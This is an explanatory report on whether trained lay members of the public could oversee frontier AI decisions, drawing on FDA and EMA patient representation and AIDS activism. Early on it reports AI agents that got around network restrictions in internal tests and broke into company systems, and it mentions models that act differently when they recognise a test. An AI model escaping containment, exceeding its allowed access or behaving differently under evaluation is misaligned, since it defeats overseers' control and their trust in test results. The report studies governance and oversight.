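# Can Trained Lay Representatives Meaningfully Oversee Frontier AI Development Decisions?

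## Who makes frontier AI decisions now, and what would a lay representative do?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them, and their executives decide what to train, how to test it, who may use it and when to stop. A few government officials can pressure these executives. One proposal to involve more people is to train members of the public in the technical basics and then give them seats on the bodies that check such decisions. These lay representatives would be people without professional training in the field whom an institution appoints to speak or vote for the public, or for an affected group, on a body that advises or decides.

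Suppose a company has trained a new model and wants its own engineers to start using it. A nine-person review committee has to agree first, and one member is a school nurse who has spent some weeks learning how developers train and test models. A few days before the meeting, she receives the test results, a description of the safeguards and any written objections from staff. At the meeting, she can ask the testers why they stopped when they did, or ask the company how it would notice if the model misbehaved. She votes, and if she is outvoted, she can put her reasons on the record. She is still on the committee some months later, when the company asks to continue training the model or to release it to the public. At the end of 2026, no arrangement that governs frontier AI is known to include a seat like hers.

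### The decisions and the evidence behind them

A frontier decision is a choice about whether or how to train, test, release, safeguard or pause a frontier model, or use it inside the company. Most of these decisions involve capability evaluations and a safety framework. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including dangerous things such as breaking into a computer network. A safety framework is a company's published rules on which test results trigger which safeguards, or a halt.

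| Frontier decision | Evidence it rests on |
|---|---|
| Training: whether to start a run or carry on with one | Forecasts from smaller models; tests on partly trained versions; the cost of computing power; how well the company can guard the finished model against theft |
| Testing: which evaluations to run, for how long, and who runs them | Specialists' accounts of how an attack or accident could happen; results from earlier models; signs that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test |
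| Internal use: whether staff, or the company's own automated systems, may use the model before the public does | Logs of the model's behaviour in test environments; incident reports; tests of whether it pursues the aims its developers intended |
| Release: to whom, and in what form | Evaluation results set against the thresholds in the safety framework; reports from people hired to break the safeguards; for downloadable models, the fact that nobody can recall them |
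| Safeguards: what to block or monitor, and how strictly | How often attackers get through; how often the model refuses harmless requests; reports of misuse |
| Pausing: whether to stop training, suspend use or withdraw a model | Investigations of incidents; evidence that a safeguard has failed; guesses about what competitors would do |

Release is the most visible of these decisions, but *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the last of potentially hundreds, made after people have already chosen which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. The paper's main example comes from OpenAI. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) got around network restrictions during the company's internal training and security tests, and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face,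 which hosts AI models and code. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July. A lay member who saw only release papers would have had no reason to ask about these incidents.

Evidence alone cannot settle these choices. A test can show that a model gives a novice real help with one step of a dangerous task, but someone still has to decide how much of that help is acceptable in return for the model's benefits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology. In the opinion piece *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that nobody elected Altman to make that trade-off, and cites a poll in which 86% of Americans backed independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026, 55%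 of respondents said that slowing AI development would be good.

This is probably the best argument for a lay seat, since a degree in machine learning gives nobody special standing to decide how much risk other people should bear. But judgements about risk are often part of the technical work. A company that picks an easy test or sets a high threshold has already accepted some danger on the public's behalf, and a representative who cannot follow the testing may never notice. Polls do not help with this, because they record a general wish for caution, while a committee has to decide about a particular model from a particular set of results.

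### Who decides in December 2026

Inside the companies, executives make most frontier decisions, and a board of directors oversees them. Some boards have a committee with substantial formal authority. In September 2024 OpenAI gave its Safety and Security Committee the right to delay a release over safety concerns. The committee then consisted of a machine-learning professor, a technology executive, a retired general and a former corporate lawyer, and OpenAI reserved no seat for the public. Boards can also fail to enforce their decisions. OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days.

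Outside evaluators are the next layer, and companies have recently promised them much more access. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving third-party evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Altman committed OpenAI to the same first step. These evaluators are specialists, and neither promise, as Rosenbacke and colleagues describe it, includes a place for anyone else. Better access also does not give evaluators authority. At most laboratories, Rosenbacke and colleagues write, an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything".

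In the United States, the main instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Under its terms, quoted in *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (Free Press Journal, 2026), each company is to run internal controls on its models during training and deployment, empower an internal team to check that the controls work, bring in "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and have an independent board committee receive reports from all of them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump told reporters AI firms should police themselves.

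The deadlines came later, after a meeting on December 3. By December 31, 2026, each of the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which signed through its AI business xAI) is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The wording is softer for the board committees. Each company "will aim" to have its committee meet by the end of January, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work.

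None of the Accord's four layers includes a seat for the public. "Independent" describes a director's relation to the company's management, so either a retired banker or a school nurse could qualify. The quoted terms would allow a company to appoint a trained lay person to its board committee but don't encourage it.

The government side of the Accord is no more open. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that negotiated the dates, and three other officials are vice chairs. On the day of the signing, Trump also suggested a 10-person board to police AI safety but did not specify who might sit on it, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). These officials have influence and can use it to push for faster development. Austin recounts that Trump had earlier threatened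 the companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow AI development, and that one of the vice chairs, Andrew Ferguson, also heads the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several of the signatories. A committee that voted for a pause might therefore face objections from its own government as well.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own regulator, with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information first reported the plan in September 2026, in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, and said the hope was to launch at the end of the year or in early 2027. The Authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but the companies have not said how it would enforce them, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority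 for Frontier AI*. The companies had first wanted a body under federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

No charter for the Authority is known to be public, so the question of a lay seat is formally open, but the names reported so far do not suggest one. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on a Chinese financial news site relaying The Information's report, lists former White House technology advisers, former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg among the people under discussion to lead it, with two well-known AI safety researchers as possible scientific advisers. The working group had not approached all of them. It also had not decided who could join the Authority, or whether the Authority would test models itself.

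The companies modelled the planned Authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. FINRA's by-laws require "public" governors to outnumber those from the industry. But a public governor is anyone without a material business tie to a broker, which can include finance professors and former regulators. A frontier AI body could copy this rule, advertise a public majority, and have no lay members. Austin worries instead that the planned Authority would answer to no government agency, whereas FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

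The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission legal power to demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it and, as a last resort, restrict or recall it. Article 67 sets up an advisory forum with a balance of industry, start-ups, small firms, civil society and academia. The Commission must choose the forum's members from "stakeholders with recognised expertise in the field of AI", which comes close to excluding lay people by definition. A consumer organisation with an AI specialist on its staff could win a seat. Article 68 creates a scientific panel of independent experts, who advise the Commission's AI Office and can alert it to a dangerous model. Neither article reserves a seat for an ordinary member of the public.

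A lay member of an advisory body would see, at best, what reaches the regulator's officials, which may not include every serious incident. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. Yet OpenAI did not report one from May 2026 that involved RubyGems, a software library service, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The institute thinks uncertainty about what the duty covers may be part of the reason.

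Britain's AI Security Institute has the expertise to test frontier models, but it can do so only by agreement with their developers. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says that the institute "is not a regulator" and lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements. Among other things, Britain has no statutory power to get access to models, no independent verification of safety claims, no mandatory incident reporting, and no power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee also found that controls on training and on use inside the companies are insufficient. If a lay representative joined the institute today, developers could still refuse the institute access to their models.

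None of the ten gaps concerns who speaks for the public. On that question, the committee takes the traditional view that the Government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. This is a serious alternative to giving lay representatives a seat. If elected people already have the job of judging acceptable risk, a lay representative such as the school nurse needs some other reason to take part.

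### Others who speak for the public

Voters choose politicians and can remove them, and politicians can help pass a law that halts a release. But they seldom have time to read evaluation reports for model after model, or the right to see those reports before the company acts. The case for a lay representative rests on filling that gap. She would work on one subject for years, on a body that meets when the decisions come up. However, she would have a weaker claim to act for the public, because she would be appointed rather than elected.

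Members of a citizens' assembly get their legitimacy from being chosen by lot, which gives a fair cross-section of the population. They hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations, usually once. A group of a hundred can also represent more of the public's disagreements than a single person can. Assemblies suit broad questions, such as how much risk is tolerable in exchange for faster medical research, and proposals for a global assembly on AI are of this type. But an assembly has usually disbanded by the time a company asks to release a particular model. A standing representative sees later cases too, and can remember what the company promised in the first. She is also exposed to the company's people for far longer, which brings friendships and loyalties.

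Experts from civil society, such as researchers at digital-rights groups, are the most likely to win the seats that exist. They bring knowledge and report to an organisation, which has its own positions and funders. Companies and governments often count them as the public's voice, but here they count as specialists because they can already follow the argument. It is uncertain whether someone who starts without that background can learn enough to oversee these decisions meaningfully.

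### What would count as influence

A lay representative has meaningful influence when she changes a decision, its conditions or its stated reasons. Suppose the nurse asks whether anyone has tested the safeguards in languages other than English, and nobody has. The committee might change the decision by delaying the release for two weeks while the company runs the tests. It might change the conditions by allowing the release in English-speaking countries only. Or the release might go ahead as planned, with the company admitting the gap in its published safety report. That last result is the weakest, since a company can change its wording and nothing else, but it gives regulators and journalists something to hold the company to.

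She needs four things to have a chance of doing any of this. The first is understanding: she must grasp the evidence well enough to see what it supports and to ask questions that a specialist has to answer. The second is access to the same information as the decision-makers, including unwelcome results, in time to use it. The third is power, which means that the committee can delay or block a decision, or at least oblige someone to answer its advice, and that her own vote or dissent counts within it. The fourth is independence, which means that her appointment, pay and prospects don't depend on the people she is there to check.

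These four conditions resemble lists that others have reached from different starting points. Rosenbacke and colleagues hold that the people in control of an AI system must have information, authority, independence and time. Here time is part of access and power, because a report that arrives the night before the meeting is of little use, and so is a veto over a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, borrows the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which outsiders can observe conduct, demand that someone justify it, and impose consequences. Rost adds that all three parts presuppose that overseers can evaluate for themselves what they oversee. Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of AI medical devices as strong on accountability by this standard, citing its public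 decision summaries, its advisory committees and its power to order recalls. The rating is one analyst's judgement, and most of those devices are far simpler than a frontier model.

Current arrangements tend to meet only some of the conditions. Outside evaluators understand the evidence and may soon see nearly all of it, but they cannot stop a release. A board committee has access and power, but its members owe their duties to the company. A legislature has power and independence but sees little of the evidence. Adding a lay member does not by itself fix any of these problems. The new member starts out weakest on understanding, and the body they join may lack something else.

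Institutions that appoint lay members often evaluate them by counting the meetings they attended and asking participants whether they were satisfied. Neither measures influence well. A representative who attended a meeting may have spoken to no effect, or only after others had made the real decision elsewhere. Satisfaction is a worse measure because it can rise as influence falls. A representative may be content because people treated her kindly and explained things well, and the company's staff may be content because she gave them no trouble, even if she had less influence than a frustrated representative who forced one delay.

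A better measure of a lay member's influence is harder to collect, because nobody can observe how the meeting would have gone without her. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest publishing how many decisions changed after a challenge, which they consider more informative than the number of outright stops. They warn that the challenge must be recorded before the decision, or the file will show only that someone listened to dissent. Even an honest count can overstate or understate her influence. An engineer with the same concern would have prompted some of the changes anyway, and the count misses cases where a company expects a certain question and runs the missing test beforehand. The most convincing evidence would compare similar decisions made with and without a lay member, or compare her vote with the specialists' votes and the final outcome. Frontier AI has no such records yet, but drug regulation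 has some, because the Food and Drug Administration publishes its advisory committees' transcripts and votes.

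## What have patient representatives changed at medicines regulators?

Medicines regulators face a problem much like the one in frontier AI. Most of the evidence about a new drug comes from the company that wants to sell it, specialists have to interpret that evidence, and somebody must decide how much risk other people should bear. Regulators in Europe and the United States have given lay people a part in these decisions since the 1990s. Most of them are patients or carers, so they know things about a disease that the specialists may not. The school nurse on the AI committee would have no obvious equivalent to that first-hand knowledge.

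### Who gets a seat, and who votes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consults outside advisory committees on some drugs, usually because the drug is controversial, of a new type or hard to judge. The members, mostly doctors and scientists, read the company's data and the FDA's own review, question both sides at a public meeting, and vote on whether, for example, a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA then makes the decision and may ignore the vote.

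Two of the seats are for lay people. Federal law requires a consumer representative, who speaks for the general public. Since 1991 the FDA has also appointed a patient representative, who has the disease in question or looks after someone with it. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers the rosters of 234 drug meetings with votes between 2013 and 2022. A patient representative was present at 233 of them and a consumer representative at 224, usually one of each.

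Sources disagree on whether patient representatives vote. The Milken Institute's *Comment Letter Optimizing FDA Advisory Committees* (2024) calls them "temporary and non-voting members". The FDA says they vote on committees for drugs and biologics (medicines made from living material, such as vaccines) but not on panels for medical devices. The records support the FDA's account, since they include votes that patients cast on drug committees. Consumer representatives also vote on drug and biologics committees but not on device panels. Federal rules, reproduced in FindLaw's *Rights and responsibilities of nonvoting members of advisory committees*, forbid members without a vote from engaging in "unseemly advocacy".

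The European Medicines Agency (EMA) involves patients in more ways. Some are full members of its management board or scientific committees and represent patients across the EU, while others comment as individuals on a single case.

| Seat | Who chooses the person | What the person sees | Vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient commenting on an EMA scientific-advice case | EMA staff, through patient organisations or a register of volunteers | Documents on the company's plans, under a confidentiality agreement | No |
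| Patient member of an EMA scientific committee | European Commission | The committee's papers | Yes |
| Patient representative on an FDA drug committee | FDA | A full meeting package, two to three weeks ahead | Yes |
| Consumer representative on an FDA drug committee | FDA, with consumer organisations taking part | The company's data and the FDA's review | Yes |
| Patient or consumer representative on an FDA device panel | As for drug committees | As for drug committees | No |

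American patient representatives don't need a scientific background, but the FDA says they do need personal experience of the disease, knowledge of most of its treatments, and the ability to be objective while representing others. The agency trains them and screens them for financial interests, although some help run patient organisations that take drug-company money. Consumer representatives can nominate themselves, or a consumer organisation can nominate them (FDA, 2024).

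Some of the people in these seats are not strictly lay. A consumer representative must be able to analyse technical data, according to the criteria listed in the National Center for Health Research's *Advisory Committee Consumer Reps Often Fail To Represent Consumer Interests*. The same article reports a complaint from a coalition of health groups that the consumer seat often goes to patients, health professionals or people with industry ties. Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, searched for committee members in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. They matched 88 of the 159 patient and consumer representatives who voted between 2007 and 2020 to at least one publication. Matching by name produces some errors, and a patient advocate can co-author a paper with researchers. Even so, studies of lay votes at the FDA probably include votes cast by professionals.

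### What patients changed in Europe

A company can ask the EMA, before starting its main trials, whether those trials will produce good enough evidence for a licence. A working party of specialists replies with a letter of advice. The company doesn't have to follow the advice, but companies that do are more likely to get a licence.

The agency asks one patient, occasionally two, to comment on about one in five of the requests that raise clinical questions. The patient reads the plans and comments in writing or at a meeting, mostly on who should be in the trial, what it should measure and whether participants could manage what it requires of them. Someone with a muscle disease might say that weekly hospital visits would be impossible, or that being able to lift a cup matters more than walking slightly further.

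Murphy, Bere and colleagues (2022), in *The Added Value of Patient Engagement in Early Dialogue at EMA*, surveyed the agency staff who coordinated these cases from 2017 to 2020. In those years 478 patients took part, and staff returned 371 surveys. In 52% of the surveys, staff reported that the patient's input led the working party to reflect further. In 20% they reported that the final letter changed, and in 15% that the patient had raised an issue the working party had not considered. In 71% they credited the patient with bringing real-life experience of the condition, though this describes the contribution rather than its effect.

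The 20% is the most useful of these figures because whether a letter changed is a yes-or-no fact. In nine out of ten cases where the letter didn't change, the patients had agreed with the company's plan. In the rest, about 8% of all cases, the patient had some disagreement or no clear view. Patients who wanted a change therefore seem to have got it more often than not, which would be surprising if the agency had invited them only for show.

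There are reasons to discount the figures, though. The people who judged the impact worked for the agency that had chosen the cases, and 91% of them had contacted the patient beforehand to explain the process, so they may have been reluctant to report that their efforts were wasted. All the authors had also worked or trained at the agency. The underlying data are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a typical change was a new main outcome for the trial or one extra sentence.

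The study also has no comparison group of similar cases without a patient, and the agency invited patients to the cases where it expected them to help. A doctor on the working party might have made some of the same points. The 15% figure comes closest to dealing with this problem, since it counts issues that the specialists had missed, but Murphy and colleagues warn that coordinators may have interpreted the question behind it in different ways.

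Murphy and colleagues also count agreement as impact, on the grounds that it confirms that regulators and developers are on the right track. This definition is too broad. Agreement may reassure the working party, but the letter would have been the same without the patient, and a representative who approved of everything would always count as having an impact.

It is also unclear whom the one or two patients in each case represent. A veteran campaigner and someone diagnosed last month may want different things from a trial, and the EMA accepts both. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and the agency has been exploring larger surveys of patients' preferences to use alongside individual comments.

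The patients' own answers are less informative because only 125 replied. Among those who attended a meeting, 86% felt the agency had taken their comments into account, compared with 76% of those who contributed only in writing. Although the patients had been invited and briefed, they still had some difficulty, mainly with complex papers and short deadlines.

If the survey is right, patients changed a fifth of the letters in cases the agency had selected for them, or roughly 4% of all requests with clinical questions. That share is small, but the companies had not yet run their trials, so patients could still affect what evidence would be available for later licensing decisions. An AI company is at a similar stage when it chooses which capability evaluations to run.

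Patients who are full members of a European scientific committee are closer to the nurse's position, since they vote and serve for years. No known study examines what they have changed.

### How much the FDA's committees matter

American committees leave better records, and the FDA tends to follow their recommendations. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, compared 298 votes on drugs from 2010 to 2021 with what the FDA had done by November 2022. The FDA's action matched the vote in 262 cases, or 88%.

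The FDA agreed with the committee much more often when the vote was positive. It approved 142 of the 147 new drugs that received a positive vote, but also 20 of the 60 that received a negative one. Approval took longer after a negative vote, with a median wait of 700 days compared with 74 after a positive vote. Weak evidence probably accounts for much of the difference in waiting time, because it gives a committee a reason to vote no and the FDA a reason to wait for another trial.

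An 88% match doesn't mean the committees determined 88% of the decisions. Daval and colleagues point out that members may have predicted what the FDA would do, or that the FDA may have assembled committees likely to agree with it.

The record on safety is mixed. RAPS's *When FDA and advisory committees disagree* describes an analysis of meetings from 2008 to 2015, 27 of which concerned safety actions such as a new warning or a withdrawal. The FDA departed from the committee's advice after 13 of these meetings, and in 12 of those cases it failed to take the safety action within a year. Daval and colleagues, who covered later years and mostly allowed the FDA more time to act, found that it had followed 23 of 26 safety votes.

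Committees also attach conditions to their support, such as further research or a restriction on the label. Zuckerman (2006), in *FDA Advisory Committees*, studied meetings from 1998 to 2005 for a non-profit health research group and found that the FDA often approved products without these conditions and rarely enforced the ones it did impose.

Lay members have only a small share of whatever power the committees hold. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* reports that the median committee had 15 members between 2017 and 2021. Usually two of them would have been lay. Canen and Iaryczower found that, on average, 86% of members voted with the winning side. In a committee of 15, that is about 13 to 2, which two lay members could not overturn. Their votes matter more in close cases. In 2018, the vote for volanesorsen was 12 to 8, so two people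 changing sides would have produced a tie, though the FDA did not approve the drug anyway.

### Do lay members vote differently?

Zuckerman compared votes by type of member in a sample of 866 votes on 89 drugs and devices. On the drug committees, physicians and members with research doctorates both voted for approval 73% of the time, and consumer representatives 75%. Zuckerman had expected the groups to differ but concluded that they voted alike. Daval and colleagues did not test whether lay members affected the committees' recommendations.

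But only 36 of the 866 votes came from consumer representatives, and another three came from patients, who all voted yes. With so few votes, the consumer representatives' underlying approval rate could be anywhere from about 59% to 86%, so Zuckerman could easily have missed a substantial difference.

The way the committees voted may also have hidden disagreement. Until 2007 members voted in turn and could hear their colleagues' votes, and Zuckerman found that some members described pressure to conform. Some voiced strong doubts about a product and then voted to approve it. A consumer representative may have voted with nine specialists because the evidence was convincing or because they didn't want to be the only one to object.

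The FDA switched to simultaneous electronic voting in 2007. Canen and Iaryczower analysed 10,390 votes from then until 2020, which makes theirs the best available evidence on this point. Their preferred analysis compared members who voted on the same question and adjusted for factors such as medical training, publications and experience. Patient and consumer representatives were 2.4 percentage points less likely to vote yes than comparable members. The margin of error runs from about 6 points less likely to 1 point more likely, so the gap may be due to chance. The gap was larger for government scientists, who were 5.8 points less likely to vote yes.

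A cruder comparison across all questions found a gap of 7.4 points between lay members and other members. Most of that gap seems to come from which products the lay members happened to vote on, because it is much smaller when members are compared on the same question.

These results make a large average difference unlikely, but smaller differences could still cancel out in the average. For example, lay members might be stricter than specialists about side effects and more lenient when a disease has no other treatment. Canen and Iaryczower did not report lay votes separately by type of question.

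*Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* (Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues, 2022) examined 49 device-panel meetings from 2011 to 2016. The study contains no lay votes, because patient and consumer representatives cannot vote on device panels. Members who were neither physicians nor biostatisticians had more than twice the physicians' odds of voting against a device, but they were engineers, epidemiologists, pharmacists and other experts, so this finding is not evidence of lay scepticism.

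Maisel-Campbell and colleagues also found that members who had attended more meetings were more likely to vote no, and Canen and Iaryczower found something similar across the FDA's committees. Experience may make members more sceptical, or sceptical members may serve for longer. Nearly all of these members were specialists, and patient representatives get little chance to gain such experience. The FDA calls on some of them several times a year and on others not once in a four-year term.

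The voting data fit two explanations for why the representatives and doctors voted similarly. The representatives may have understood the evidence well enough to reach the same conclusions, or they may have followed the doctors' lead, in which case the committee would have lost little by leaving them out.

Patient representatives may also influence decisions through discussion, which votes don't capture. FDA guidance quoted by Kanter and Mankowitz describes a member's "contribution to the discussion" as his or her main impact. Canen and Iaryczower built a statistical model of how committees learn during a meeting and estimated that 14 of the 15 they studied kept asking questions for as long as even one member wanted to. They also estimated that less time for questions would generally make the recommendations less accurate. If the model is right, a single persistent lay member could keep the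 committee asking about a subject until the company gave a proper answer.

*Assessing Perspectivalism in Patient Participation* (2018) analyses the deliberations at 163 FDA drug committee meetings. It concludes that the patient and consumer programmes did not adequately ensure that patients' experiences entered the discussion or the resulting policy. It also supports the concern that such programmes can marginalise patients further, perhaps because an agency that has appointed a representative believes it has already listened to patients. No known study identifies an FDA decision that changed because of a lay member's vote or question.

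### Eteplirsen

In the best-known American case of patient influence, the influence came mainly from people who had no seat. In 2016 the FDA was considering eteplirsen, a drug from the company Sarepta for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. This inherited disease destroys the muscles, mostly in boys, and is eventually fatal. The FDA had approved no drug for it, and the main study of eteplirsen had involved only 12 boys.

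A patient organisation brought hundreds of patients, carers and supporters to the committee's meeting, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Role of Patient Advocacy in the AdComm Process*. The committee still voted 7 to 3 against full approval, with three abstentions, and 8 to 5 against accelerated approval. Accelerated approval lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease on early signs reasonably likely to predict a benefit, while the company runs further trials. BioWorld's *FDA to advisory committees we hear your opinion but* reports that one member then said he had meant to vote for accelerated approval, which would have made the result 7 to 6 against. The FDA granted accelerated approval in September 2016.

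Ellis Unger, a senior official in the FDA's drug office, challenged the decision. He argued that listening to patients means finding out what matters to them, and that the agency should not approve drugs on "anecdotal testimony that is not corroborated by data".

Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre and had overruled the reviewers, defended the approval on scientific and legal grounds. The drug appeared to raise levels of dystrophin, the muscle protein that people with Duchenne lack. Woodcock judged that even a small rise was reasonably likely to help, and that Congress had created accelerated approval for this sort of disease. Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, let the decision stand. The approval also has a moral defence, since boys who were losing the ability to walk could not wait years for a larger trial, and they and their parents would suffer most if the drug failed.

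The moral argument is strong on how much risk is acceptable, since doctors have no special authority over patients on that question. But the eteplirsen dispute was largely about whether the drug worked. Parents could describe what they had seen in their sons, but the study had so few boys, and the disease varies so much, that nobody could tell from those accounts how much the drug had done. Rand and Eisenkraft Klein (2025), in *What Can We Learn from Patient Input at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings?*, see a general tension between asking committee members to judge clinical evidence and asking them to listen to personal experience.

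No one can be sure that the campaign changed the outcome, because Woodcock's stated reasons concerned the protein and the law. If it did, it had meaningful influence, and it arguably weakened the scrutiny that the committee was there to provide. The Petrie-Flom Center's *The Ethical Involvement of Patients in FDA Regulatory Evaluation of New Products* cites both eteplirsen and flibanserin, a drug for low sexual desire in women, as cases in which patients had a substantial voice and the outcome was controversial. The committee voted against flibanserin at one meeting and for it at a later one, and the FDA then approved it.

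Leah Rand, a researcher at Harvard Medical School, and colleagues analysed 1,481 testimonies from FDA drug meetings between 2015 and 2023. HealthDay's *Most Speakers at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings Support Drug Approval* reports that 82% of speakers backed approval and 11% opposed it. Rand said in the Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug-approval hearings?* in December 2025 that 99% of the patients and relatives with experience of the drug were in favour. She suspects that people with bad experiences are missing from the hearings. Many patients can't afford the trip, and drug companies pay for some of those who come. By contrast, 72% of speakers from public health groups with no tie to a particular disease opposed approval.

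Lay committee members, by contrast, vote much like the specialists and are, if anything, slightly less likely to vote yes. Reading the full papers and having to answer for a vote may make people more critical than speaking for a few minutes at a microphone would. But the FDA chooses its representatives partly for their objectivity, so they may have been more cautious to begin with.

### The committees stop meeting

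The lay seats matter only when the FDA calls a meeting, and the agency can usually choose whether to call one. Daval and colleagues counted 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. They cite an earlier study that found the share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. They suggest several possible reasons, including the resources needed to prepare for meetings and a greater reliance on the FDA's internal reviews.

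Califf, who returned as commissioner in 2022, also wanted the committees to vote less often. He said in 2023 that their purpose was advice, not "gladiator votes", and that full-time civil servants should decide on approvals. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter on drug safety, objects that a vote allows members to record their overall view after a long discussion. Lay members have particular reason to care about this, because an official summary can omit one person's remarks more easily than a vote.

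The decline steepened in 2025. By December the FDA had cancelled "pretty much all the meetings", Rand told the Harvard Gazette. The agency had instead convened ad hoc panels, which Rand said had apparent intellectual conflicts of interest on the administration's favourite topics. Marty Makary, who became commissioner that year, promised to keep people with industry conflicts off the advisory committees. This could make the members more independent, but only if the committees meet.

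It is unclear how far regular meetings have resumed in 2026, and no count for the year is known. In October 2026, Kanter and Mankowitz were still recommending changes to the disclosure form that members file before each meeting. The law still requires a consumer representative on the drug committees, but the FDA can approve a drug without convening a committee.

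## How did AIDS activists gain expertise that scientists accepted?

By the time the FDA appointed its first patient representatives in 1991, people with AIDS and their friends had spent several years teaching themselves medicine and arguing with the agency. AIDS is the late stage of infection with HIV, a virus that destroys the immune system, and in the late 1980s most patients died within a few years. AZT, the only approved drug against the virus, had severe side effects. The activists wanted better drugs quickly, and they came to think scientists were testing drugs the wrong way.

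The sociologist Steven Epstein interviewed AIDS activists, researchers and officials. In *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995), he describes four ways the activists got scientists to take them seriously. They learned the science, claimed to speak for the patients whom trials needed, tied moral arguments to scientific ones, and took sides in existing disputes among experts.

### Learning the science

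Many of the best-known activists belonged to ACT UP (the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power), a protest group that began in New York in 1987. Mark Harrington, a leader of its Treatment & Data Committee, had studied German critical theory at Harvard and was writing film scripts. He stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members. Brenda Lein, in San Francisco, took home a foot-high stack of papers and read it about ten times before it made sense. The activists also had teachers, including Iris Long, an ACT UP member who had been a pharmaceutical chemist for 20 years.

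Epstein (1996) explains in *Impure Science* that AIDS activists often started with the plan for a single trial rather than with textbooks, and worked outwards to how the drug acted, how the virus copied itself, and which committees approved such research. A lay member of an AI committee could learn similarly, starting from one model's test results.

The activists took years to gain this expertise. Douglas Richman, a virologist who ran AIDS trials, recalled an early talk by Harrington that he "would have punished a medical student for", but by 1994 he considered Harrington a sophisticated contributor. Anthony Fauci, who headed the government institute that funded the main network of AIDS trials, thought that some activists had no idea what they were talking about and that others were "brilliant". Epstein acknowledges that such praise may have been flattery, so the changes that scientists agreed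 to are better evidence of the activists' expertise.

### Who should be allowed into a trial?

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the new drug or to a placebo or older treatment. Many AIDS researchers also wanted the patients to be as alike as possible, so they turned away people with unusual blood results and people who took other medicines. When patients are alike, their health varies less for reasons unrelated to the drug, so a smaller trial can detect its effect. Alvan Feinstein, a Yale authority on trials, had called this the "fastidious" approach in 1983 and contrasted it with "pragmatic" trials, which accept the mixture of patients that doctors actually treat.

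The activists took the pragmatic side. People with AIDS often had several infections and took a drug for each, so strict entry rules excluded most of them from trials. At one New York site, researchers screened 150 people for a trial of the drug ddI and found three who qualified. Terry Sutton, a San Francisco activist, was going blind from a viral infection. He could not join a trial of a drug for it because he had already tried another one, and he said that "you only get to be a pure subject once."

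Strict rules meant to protect the data also made it less reliable. Some patients lied to get into trials. Others secretly took extra medicines, or shared their pills so that nobody had only the placebo. Researchers could not tell how much this had distorted the data. Even if every patient followed the rules, doctors might not learn from a trial of unusually similar patients how the drug would affect everyone else.

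David Byar, a government statistician, answered that if chance alone decides who gets the drug, people who take other medicines will end up in both groups in similar proportions, and the comparison remains fair. Results will vary more from patient to patient, however, so the trial needs more people. If looser rules double the variance, the trial needs about twice as many participants, but a site that can accept 75 of every 150 candidates instead of three will still finish much sooner.

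The activists could also argue that broad trials were fairer, since women, drug users and ethnic minorities deserved the same chance to try a promising drug. Researchers who defended narrow entry rules therefore had to answer a moral objection as well as a statistical one.

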